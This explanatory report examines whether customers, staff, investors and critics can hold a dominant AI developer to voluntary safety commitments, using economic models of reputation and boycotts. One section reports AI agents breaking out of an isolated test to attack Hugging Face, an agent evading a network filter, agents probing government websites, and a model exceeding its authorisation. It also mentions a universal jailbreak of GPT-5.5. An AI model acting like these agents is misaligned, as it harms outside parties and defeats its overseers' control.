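# Can reputation and outside pressure hold a dominant AI developer to its safety commitments?

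## Voluntary safety commitments, outside sanctions and dominant developers

In AI governance, a voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law obliges a developer to make. Since 2023, most of the large AI developers have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, to publish what they find and, in some cases, to hold a model back when they cannot make it safe enough. No court or regulator has the job of enforcing these promises, so any penalty for breaking one has to come mainly from other people, such as customers who switch to a competitor or engineers who resign.

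Suppose a developer is about a year ahead of every rival and has promised not to release any model that could carry out serious cyberattacks until the model has safeguards that outside testers cannot get around. Its new model can carry out such attacks, and the testers can still get around the safeguards. The company wants to release the model anyway, because each month of delay costs it a lot of revenue. Customers who object have no comparable model to switch to. Could outsiders do anything to change the company's mind, or to make it regret the release enough to behave differently next time?

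A company in this position would probably rewrite its policy before the release, perhaps a week before, rather than openly defy it. That is still a breach if one judges the company by its original promise, and it is the kind outsiders are most likely to miss.

### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Later signatories brought the total to 16. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, sets out eight promises:

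1. to attack their own models in search of flaws ("red teaming"), with inside and outside testers, in areas that include biological and cyber risks;
2. to share information about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
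5. to give users a way to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. to report publicly on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model;
7. to do research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build systems that help with large problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The promises covered only models more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023, and they were to lapse once regulation dealt with substantially the same issues. The announcement contained no terms on enforcement or compliance. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed to one legal risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as deceptive.

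The bigger gap for the developer in the example is that none of the eight promises forbids the release. Ee and O'Brien pointed this out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* soon after the announcement. The companies agreed to test, but they did not agree on how the results should affect a decision to deploy, or even on whether senior managers had to see the results before deciding. A developer could run the tests, publish alarming findings and release the model the next day without breaking any of the eight promises.

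The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dated 21 May 2024 in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), go further on this point. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning its own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the large American companies along with Mistral AI and Cohere, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East, and Samsung, Naver and Zhipu.ai from Asia.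 More companies had joined by February 2025.

So under the Seoul text, the release in the example could be a plain breach, depending on where the developer set its threshold. Each company decides for itself what counts as intolerable, and a vague threshold is hard to breach.

OpenAI's safety documentation for its most recent release, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that both new models reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. OpenAI released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. This is not a breach, and OpenAI reported the finding openly. But the company itself set the threshold, determined that the models had reached it and decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

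Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and US medical device regulation, on six criteria from political theory. Voluntary commitments did worst, "failing" on four of the six criteria. For accountability, outsiders had to be able to see what the company does, and some forum had to be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. Rost found none of these three conditions in place. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, in ways that some observers called a weakening, no outside body could object or demand a justification.

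Rost stresses that these are one analyst's ratings, and he credits the companies with building more safety infrastructure than any law required. He was looking for a body with formal standing, such as a regulator or a board of inspectors, so his method leaves open the role of customers, employees and investors. These groups have no formal authority over a release decision, but they can penalize a company for one.

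### Who can make a breach costly

A non-state sanction is a penalty that private parties impose on a developer for breaking a safety commitment. These parties differ in what they can withhold.

| Who | What they can withhold | What they could do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Revenue | Cancel contracts, or decline to renew them |
| Staff | Labour | Resign, refuse to work on the release, turn down job offers |
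| Investors | Capital | Sell their stakes, or stay out of the next funding round |
| Suppliers | Chips and cloud computing | Refuse to sell or rent further capacity |
| Evaluators | Endorsement | Decline to vouch for the model, or stop working with the company |
| Press and campaigners | Good name | Publicise the breach and keep it in public view |

The first four groups control something the developer needs to operate, while evaluators, journalists and campaigners can mostly only criticise. The economist Albert Hirschman described two basic responses to a failing organisation, which he called exit (leaving) and voice (staying and complaining). Criticism is a form of voice, and it does the developer no harm unless someone acts on it. A damning article reduces a company's revenue only if some readers cancel contracts, and an open letter from staff slows a project only if some signatories stop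 working on it. Criticism still matters a good deal, because people who could leave may learn from it that they have a reason to, and because a company may change course to keep them. But a company can ignore criticism if it is sure that nobody will leave.

In a similar case from April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not run the tests needed to confirm this for the final version, and OpenAI released the model to the public.

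The institute is a government body, so this was not strictly private pressure. But it has no power to block a release or demand changes, and Rost notes that companies can stop cooperating with it at any time, so its position is much like a private evaluator's. Its criticism seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI says it repaired the flaw, but the missing confirmation did not delay the launch. None of this proves that GPT-5.5 was unsafe or that OpenAI broke a promise. Transformer's editor wrote that the model might well be fine, but objected that the company had no obligation to listen.

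Withdrawal costs the developer something, though the amount varies. Some of the loss is direct, such as revenue from a cancelled contract. Some is a reputational penalty, the loss that comes from others trusting the company less. For example, a hospital that reads about the broken promise may also start to doubt the company's assurances about patient data, and ask for stricter terms or a lower price. Fines and damages are not part of this penalty, because courts and regulators impose them regardless of what customers think.

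The table leaves out third parties harmed by misuse of the released model. If somebody uses it to attack a water company, the people who lose their water supply have the strongest reason to object, but they may never have bought anything from the developer, worked for it or owned its shares, and so have nothing to withhold.

### What makes a developer dominant

A dominant developer holds most of the relevant AI capability, so others have no close substitute for what it offers. People also call a company "dominant" if it has a large market share or controls much of the world's computing power. These three kinds of dominance are distinct, and they weaken different sanctions.

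Customers lose leverage over a developer when its model is more capable than any other. If the leading model can find security flaws that no other model finds, a bank that boycotts it on principle accepts worse protection than its competitors have. A large market share alone does not remove customers' leverage. A company might serve most of the market because it is cheap or because its software came first, even though its model is no better than the next one. Its customers could then leave within months if they cared enough.

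A developer can also lead in a capability without selling the model to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model called Mythos that Transformer judged slightly better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5, but the general public could not buy it.

Suppliers lose their leverage over a developer that owns its chips and data centres, because it does not have to ask anyone for more computing power. Control of computing power may also matter most over time, because a rival that cannot get chips cannot catch up. A developer with enough of the supply could therefore turn a short lead into a lasting one.

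How long the lead lasts matters as much as how large it is. If a customer needs six months to switch providers, a rival that will catch up in two months is a real alternative, even if its current model is clearly worse. The developer in the example is dangerous because its customers would have to wait a year for a rival to catch up.

### How concentrated the frontier is now

By this standard no developer is dominant today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on a capabilities index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. In July 2026 it published a count of how often the lead on that index had changed. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026 the lead changed 17 times. The median stay at the top in that period was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's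 o1, was 98 days.

These numbers overstate turnover at the frontier because they count models rather than developers. When OpenAI replaces its own leading model with a better one, it keeps the lead. A newer table from Epoch AI, with data as of 1 September 2026, lists the developer of each record-setting model. It shows that the lead passed from one developer to another only nine times over the same period, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, until June 2026, it lost the lead just twice, both times to Google, for 16 days and then for 23. It led on 596 of 635 days, or 94% of the time.

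That run did not amount to dominance, because rivals were never far behind. OpenAI's widest lead in that period was probably in December 2024, when o1 scored about 7.5 points above the best model from any other company. The frontier has since advanced about 14 points a year, so the lead was roughly half a year's progress. Google closed the gap in a little over three months, so a customer unhappy with OpenAI that winter could have switched to a comparable model by spring.

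Customers can also fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing consent. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A model four months behind is probably good enough for drafting contracts, but it may not be for defending a network against attackers who have the newest model.

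The rankings of autumn 2026 are just as crowded, and the leader depends on the measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's model first on Epoch's index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but three points behind it in software engineering. Google led a different index until Anthropic's next model passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved into second place on that index by 17 November, ahead of Google, which scored 60. In blind comparisons the week before, users preferred Google's model and Meta's came third, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

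Several of the changes at the top fall within the margin of error, and Epoch AI notes that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. In the June 2026 change, for example, Claude Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data but a fraction of a point behind it in the earlier edition. Public rankings also miss much of what companies keep private. Epoch's earlier table lists an early version of Mythos without a score, so a developer could be further ahead in private than the index shows. Capability scores also don't measure market share or control of the chips.

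Lasting dominance is still hypothetical. The closest recorded case is GPT-4's year as the leading model, but safety commitments were hardly tested during that time. The White House commitments came four months into that year and applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4. The companies made the Seoul commitments almost three months after the year ended.

Evidence about outside pressure on a dominant developer therefore has to come from AI companies with close rivals and from other industries. This evidence is probably biased in two directions. Customers who punished a company in a competitive market could switch to a rival, so their success is a poor guide to what a dominant developer's customers could achieve. On the other hand, a company with rivals seven weeks behind loses far more by delaying a release than a company with a year's lead, and may break promises that the second company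 could more easily keep.

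## The case that reputation can hold a developer to its word

Economists have an old explanation for why firms keep promises that no court enforces. A firm that cheats its customers gains once and then loses business for years. If the lost business is worth more than the gain, even a selfish firm will keep its word. If this also holds for AI developers, outsiders can get a company to keep its safety commitments by making them unprofitable to break, even if no one at the company cares about safety.

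### When cheating does not pay

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) examines when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if buyers cannot check quality before they pay and no government enforces the contract. Managers in the model want only wealth. A firm that sells one customer worse goods than promised makes an extra profit in that period, but by the next period every customer knows, and nobody pays that firm for high quality again.

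Even such fast and complete punishment isn't always enough to keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm earns no surplus on future sales. It loses nothing when its customers leave, so it cheats. Honesty is more profitable only if the firm can keep charging more than its costs, and if the total future surplus from honest sales, valued today, is larger than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the higher price to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour.

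For an AI developer, one can write the condition for keeping a promise as

G ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d)

Here G is the one-time gain from a breach, p is the chance that outsiders detect it and recognise it as a breach, L is the loss they then impose each year, and d is the weight the developer puts on next year's money relative to this year's. The loss starts next year and never stops, so its value today is L × (d + d² + d³ + …), which equals L × d/(1 − d). In Klein and Leffler's model, customers always find out, so p is 1.

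Suppose the developer from the earlier example would gain $10bn by releasing its model without the safeguards it promised. If outsiders notice, they cost it $2bn a year, and d is 0.9, so d/(1 − d) is 9. These numbers are invented. The table shows how much the threat is worth under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Value of the threat | Does it outweigh a $10bn gain? |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | $9bn | No |
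| p = 0.8 | $14.4bn | Yes |
| p = 0.8, but the developer is less patient (d = 0.8) | $6.4bn | No |
| p = 0.8, but outsiders forgive after three years | $3.9bn | No |

With the original d, the promise holds once p is above about 0.56. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on public anger, because at p = 0.8 outsiders would have to keep up the penalty for twelve years before it outweighed the gain. Klein and Leffler's customers can keep up the penalty without staying angry, because they expect the firm to cheat them again and so have their own interest in staying away.

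Game theorists study the same problem as a repeated game, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to each other's past behavior. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the rounds continue with no known end, cooperation can last, because a player who cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. Klein and Leffler point out that their mechanism has this form and fails if the end date is known. A firm has no future sales to protect in the last round, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and stop paying for quality in that round, so the round before it becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The mechanism can still work if the end date is uncertain. But a developer that expects its next model to put it beyond the reach of its customers is in something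 like a last round, which is one way dominance can weaken a developer's incentive to keep its word.

These results show that cooperation is possible but don't guarantee it. If customers don't react to a breach, L is zero and the developer has no selfish reason to keep its promise.

Unlike a drop in ordinary quality, a broken safety commitment may also leave the product unchanged for the customer. One of Klein and Leffler's examples of a hard-to-measure promise is the taste of a hamburger, which the buyer finds out at the first bite. But a law firm that uses a model to draft contracts gets the same contracts whether or not the developer skipped a test for help with biological weapons. The firm's partners would leave over the skipped test only if they cared about the risk to strangers, or if they took it as evidence that the developer would probably cut corners on their confidential files too.

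Klein and Leffler also explain that a firm can make itself easier to trust by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an advertising campaign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. This spending works like collateral, and AI developers have put up a huge amount of it, whether or not they meant to. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800bn on computing power, and it must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. A company that cannot cut its costs suffers more from a boycott than one that can. But the same bills also make a delayed release more painful, so they raise G as well as L. And as long as computing power is scarce, Anthropic could perhaps resell what it didn't need, which would reduce its losses.

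### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for years that a reputation for safety is a competitive advantage. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company attracts staff and customers by doing something visibly responsible, and its rivals copy the practice to win them back. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic invested in it early, when it had little commercial use, and some researchers joined for that reason. Other companies then built their own interpretability teams. Anthropic lost its advantage as a result, but Amodei thought the field as a whole was better off.

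If he is right, a company with a bad name incurs L gradually, as engineers take other offers and contracts go elsewhere, without anyone having to organise a boycott.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has said Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand. This is plausible for safety measures that benefit the customer directly. A bank, for example, does not want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. But the bank gains no more than anyone else from testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, so it has little reason to pay extra for that testing.

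The State of AI, a little-known website, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. He resigned in September. Anthropic's reputation therefore helped it hire him but not keep him, though one researcher is weak evidence either way.

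There is better evidence that rivals copy each other, at least in the safety documents they publish. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments came within days of Google DeepMind's framework. So the companies may have been responding to governments as much as to each other.

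Publishing a framework is also much easier than holding back a model. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with standing access inside the company) on its own, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. This fits the company's founding view. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described that view in 2023 as the belief that Anthropic cannot lead on safety without building advanced models. A company with this view will not fall far behind to set an example. So the race to the top seems to stall at slowing down, the hardest step, even for Anthropic, which believes in that race more than any other company.

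A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who reports experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, objected to the claim that companies can simply break them. The reader argued that a company that does so looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and employees, risks liability for deceptive advertising and for misleading shareholders, and has to dismantle teams and habits that have grown up around the promise. This is one person's comment, and the liability is a matter of law rather than reputation. But the point about employees seems right. People recruited with a promise can be disappointed when the company breaks it, a problem the company would not have if it had never made the promise.

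A company that advertises a safety policy puts up its reputation as collateral, in Klein and Leffler's sense, and stands to lose it by breaking the policy. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and a cautious one can avoid the risk by keeping its policy vague.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its reputation

Anthropic published its prospectus, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026, ahead of its planned share offering. A prospectus must list the risks to investors, and Anthropic's list takes up 93 of the 335 pages.

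Several of Anthropic's warnings to investors concern its reputation. Its models may develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could make "reputational harm" more likely, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warned that its brand and results could suffer if it fails to manage safety risks, and that its stance on sensitive issues could provoke a backlash from customers, governments, employees and advocacy groups. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that a failure could damage the trust of its business customers.

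This is roughly what the theory needs. The people who run the company are telling investors that L is not zero.

Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at *any* frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. That warning is less helpful to the theory. Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, a firm that cheats bears only part of the loss and honest firms bear the rest. People generally know which company made which AI model. But if they respond to an accident by distrusting AI in general, the careless developer bears a smaller share of the penalty, and a careful one benefits less from its care.

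The prospectus also shows that refusing to drop a restriction can hurt a developer's reputation. Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, a term that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or decide against them. A developer's reputation depends on what its customers want, and some may want fewer limits.

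The S-1's warnings are decent evidence that Anthropic's lawyers think a reputational loss is possible, but poor evidence of how large or likely it would be. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and thezvi says such documents are mostly repetitive boilerplate. The disclosures are for legal protection, because shareholders may sue over an omitted risk that later came true, while listing a remote risk has almost no downside. Candour does carry some legal risk, though. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes Anthropic's warning that others may use its public statements about AI risk against it in litigation.

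Supporters of this argument can point to at least three times since 2024 when OpenAI changed course under pressure.

### OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company (a non-disparagement clause) or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, expecting to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

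Former employees and the press wanted OpenAI to drop the clauses and not cancel people's equity. On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the equity provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published company documents that gave OpenAI this power over equity, some signed by Altman. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the clauses, unless the promise had been mutual, and that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

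Reputation was very probably the cause here. No court had ruled against OpenAI, no regulator had publicly stepped in, and the company gave way within a week. Two leaders of its safety research had resigned that same week, so it had good reason to worry about what its remaining staff thought.

But OpenAI conceded very little. By its own account it had never taken back anyone's equity, so it gave up a threat it had not carried out. The threat had also lost much of its value by then, because the clauses were meant to prevent bad publicity and were now causing it.

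This also did not breach a safety commitment, because OpenAI had never promised not to use such clauses. But former employees are among the people most likely to know about a breach, so releasing them from the clauses probably raised p for every promise OpenAI made afterwards.

### OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. From 2019 the nonprofit's board controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. OpenAI presented this control as a safeguard, because the board's duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in it but would no longer control it.

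Opponents wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competitor, went to court, and a coalition of California charities objected. In April 2025 a group including former OpenAI employees and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter against the plan. They addressed it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states and could have sued to block the change.

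On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025, with safety and governance conditions that the attorneys general had negotiated.

OpenAI gave up more in this concession than in the first, but less than it may seem. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board, but investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, which was a large part of what they had wanted. OpenAI was also short of time, since SoftBank, its largest new investor, could invest less if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. A long fight with two state governments could have hurt OpenAI much more than the compromise did.

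It is hard to credit this mainly to reputation. The letter's signers had no power over OpenAI, so they wrote to the people who did. The public campaign probably made it easier for two elected officials to be firm, but without the officials' legal powers, OpenAI could have gone ahead despite the criticism.

### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra, August to September 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be working inside an isolated cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

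On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI responded by pausing all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

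Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have asked for these particular steps, but the company was under pressure. Outside researchers had published a critical account of the Hugging Face attack, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, and Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, though Axios reported that this had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

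OpenAI probably lost more from this change than from the other two, though it has not put a figure on the loss. It lost weeks of training and an entire release. In late October, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI's next model came out. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap did not last long.

Reputation is only one possible reason OpenAI halted the rollout. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 in its own tests, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Another break-in could also have led to lawsuits or new laws. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compared the decision to that of a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. He thought it odd that anyone would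 debate whether to release such a product. But a carmaker would also have to consider recalls and liability, so if the comparison is apt, reputation may have played a fairly small part in OpenAI's decision.

On the other hand, the July attack must have made OpenAI's next failure much easier to notice and much harder to excuse, which raised both p and L in the formula. OpenAI became more cautious soon afterwards, as one would expect if reputation mattered, but also if the attack had simply frightened its engineers. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because they don't know how the company made the decision. In the same collection of comments, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

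### Were the demands cheap and the breaches visible?

A sceptic can object that reputation works only in easy cases, where the company loses little by giving way and everyone can see what it did. Success in those cases would be weak evidence that reputation can hold a company to a promise that costs billions to keep and that it can break by quietly editing a policy.

The exit agreements fit this objection very well. OpenAI lost almost nothing by meeting the demand, and anyone could read the leaked documents that served as evidence. The restructuring was just as visible, since OpenAI had announced it, but the stakes were much higher, and the company gave way only in part and to people with legal powers. GPT-6.1 is the hardest case for the sceptic, because shelving it was expensive and the fault was in internal test results that outsiders had not seen, but it also has the most alternative explanations.

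Supporters of the argument can reply that their formula predicts this pattern of easy wins, since a threat should work when G is small and p is high. That seems right, but it concedes most of the sceptic's point. The developer with a year's lead has a large G, and it can keep p low by rewriting its policy a week before the release.

Demands that are easy to meet can also fail. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though the UK's AI Security Institute could not confirm that the company had repaired the model's safeguards. Waiting for that confirmation would probably have been a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than shelving GPT-6.1 was later. Few people outside the company knew before the launch that the confirmation was missing, so p may have been too low for the threat to affect OpenAI's decision.

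The three cases may also understate the effect of reputation. If the threat to a company's reputation works perfectly, managers drop a bad plan before anyone outside hears of it, leaving no scandal or reversal to record. Nobody knows how many releases OpenAI or its rivals have delayed for this reason. Internal records could settle the question if they showed managers holding back a model that worked well and would have sold well, mainly because they had promised to and feared the public reaction. None of the three cases includes such records.

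## The case that outside pressure fails against a dominant developer

Reputation keeps a company honest when G ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d), meaning that the one-time gain from a breach is no larger than the expected penalty. Dominance can change all four terms in ways that make a breach more attractive. Outside pressure could therefore fail even if a dominant developer's managers care as much about safety as anyone else's and the public is just as angry, because those managers would have less to fear from that anger.

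### What dominance does to each term

L, the loss that outsiders impose each year, probably changes most when a developer becomes dominant. Suppose a developer with close rivals earns $20bn a year more than its costs, and a breach drives away a tenth of that surplus, so L is $2bn. The developer then becomes dominant, and its surplus grows to $50bn. A breach makes its customers as angry as before, but they have no comparable model to switch to, so it loses only 1% of the surplus and L falls to $0.5bn.

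With p at 0.8 and d at 0.9, the threat falls from $14.4bn to $3.6bn, below the $10bn that the developer in the earlier example would gain by breaking its promise. Even if outsiders were certain to notice, the threat would be only $4.5bn, so better monitoring alone would not hold the developer to its promise.

Staff lose some leverage too, because an engineer who wants to work on the most capable models has only one possible employer. But an engineer who moves to a weaker company may earn just as much, so staff probably give up less by resigning than customers do by cancelling.

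G rises when releasing early is worth more. A dominant developer can charge more for each month of early access, and may fear that a delay would let a rival catch up and end its dominance. This is the weakest part of the argument, because customers with no alternative will still be there in six months, so the developer loses less by waiting.

If the company uses its strongest models only internally, outsiders have no product to test, so p falls. If it expects to get so far ahead that later opinion no longer matters to it, d falls too, because the penalty lasts only while the company still needs outsiders. A 10% chance of this each year would multiply d by 0.9, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.81.

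The table changes one term at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Change | Value of the threat | Gain from the breach | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14.4bn | $10bn | Yes |
| L falls from $2bn to $0.5bn | $3.6bn | $10bn | No |
| G rises from $10bn to $15bn | $14.4bn | $15bn | No |
| p falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | $7.2bn | $10bn | No |
| d falls from 0.9 to 0.81 | $6.8bn | $10bn | No |

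If all four changes happened together, the company would weigh a gain of $15bn against a threat worth less than $1bn.

### Customers who leave and customers who complain

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked what makes a failing organisation recover. He thought managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could leave, but that people who can easily leave are less likely to complain. So a monopolist may hear many complaints, since its customers can't leave, and still ignore them because it won't lose revenue.

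Hirschman worried that a few small rivals could make things worse by drawing away a monopolist's most demanding customers. A monopolist that can survive without those customers may be glad to see them go. His example was the Nigerian railway, which offered poor service even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The shippers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to have fought for a better railway, switched to lorries. Public funding meant that the railway's managers could survive without them.

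In an opinion piece for PYMNTS, Ramsi Woodcock applies the argument to dominant companies with small competitors. Most customers can't leave the dominant company, but the activists can, so it escapes the pressure campaign they would have led.

The same could happen to a dominant AI developer. After a breach, a university that takes safety seriously might move to a smaller developer, or to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. The dominant company would lose a little revenue and a customer that would have asked to see test results before renewing its contract. The remaining customers would be those that mind breaches least. The formula includes the lost revenue but not this change in the customer base, which means the next breach would be harder to detect and would lose the company less revenue.

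Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice. In a follow-up article, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, he wrote that he had treated the time and effort of complaining as a burden, but that it can sometimes become a benefit. People may find it rewarding to fight for something they believe in. This could explain why campaigners keep going against a company that ignores them.

### Why medieval merchants needed a guild

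*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) presents the best-known model of how weak parties can discipline a strong one. Medieval rulers wanted foreign merchants to come and pay taxes, and promised to protect them. Once the merchants arrived with their goods, a ruler could rob them, or save money by leaving them unprotected. In Boston, England, around 1241, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of not repaying a loan, and English merchants responded by beating and robbing the Flemings. Merchants rarely had the military power to retaliate, so their main threat was to stay away.

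Greif presents the model in more detail in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. If x merchants come to a city in a year, they create trade worth f(x). This value reaches its maximum at x\* merchants, and more merchants add nothing. The ruler takes a share t of the value in tax and spends a share c on protection, so he earns (t − c) × f(x) if he is honest. If he leaves a fraction e of the merchants unprotected, he saves e × c × f(x) that year. Every merchant brings the same amount of trade, and the game repeats forever.

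Suppose the best number of merchants is 1,000, and together they create trade worth 1,000,000 coins. If some stay away, the value falls by the square of the number missing. The ruler taxes 15% and spends 5% on protection, and d is 0.9. These numbers are invented but fit the model's assumptions.

**Only the victim leaves.** If the ruler cheats one merchant, he saves 50 coins. The merchant never returns, and the value of trade falls by one coin. The ruler therefore loses a tenth of a coin a year, which is worth 0.9 coins today, so he cheats. In general, the ruler's net gain from cheating slightly more merchants is

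c × f(x\*) − d/(1 − d) × (t − c) × x\* × f′(x\*)

where f′(x\*) is the value that one more merchant would add. At the best volume of trade this is zero, so the second term disappears and only the gain is left. It makes no difference how patient the ruler is, because his patience multiplies a loss of zero.

**The victim's friends leave too.** If six associates join the boycott, trade falls by 49 coins and the ruler's loss is worth 44 coins, so he still comes out ahead. A larger group would deter him in this example. But in the model each merchant accounts for a negligible share of trade, so a boycott by any fixed number of friends per victim costs the ruler almost nothing.

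If a guild announces an embargo and every merchant leaves, the ruler loses 100,000 coins a year, which is worth 900,000 today. Cheating every merchant in the city would save him only 50,000, so he keeps his word. The condition is now c ≤ d/(1 − d) × (t − c), which depends on the value of the average merchant to him rather than the marginal one, and the average merchant is worth a lot.

**Some merchants ignore the embargo.** When most merchants have left, each one who remains is valuable to the ruler, so he has good reason to treat them well and can offer them attractive terms. In the example, up to 971 merchants could trade safely during the embargo, each protected by the threat to leave if cheated. An embargo with that many exceptions costs the ruler about 84 coins a year, which has a present value of 757 coins, so he could profit by cheating 16 merchants at once.

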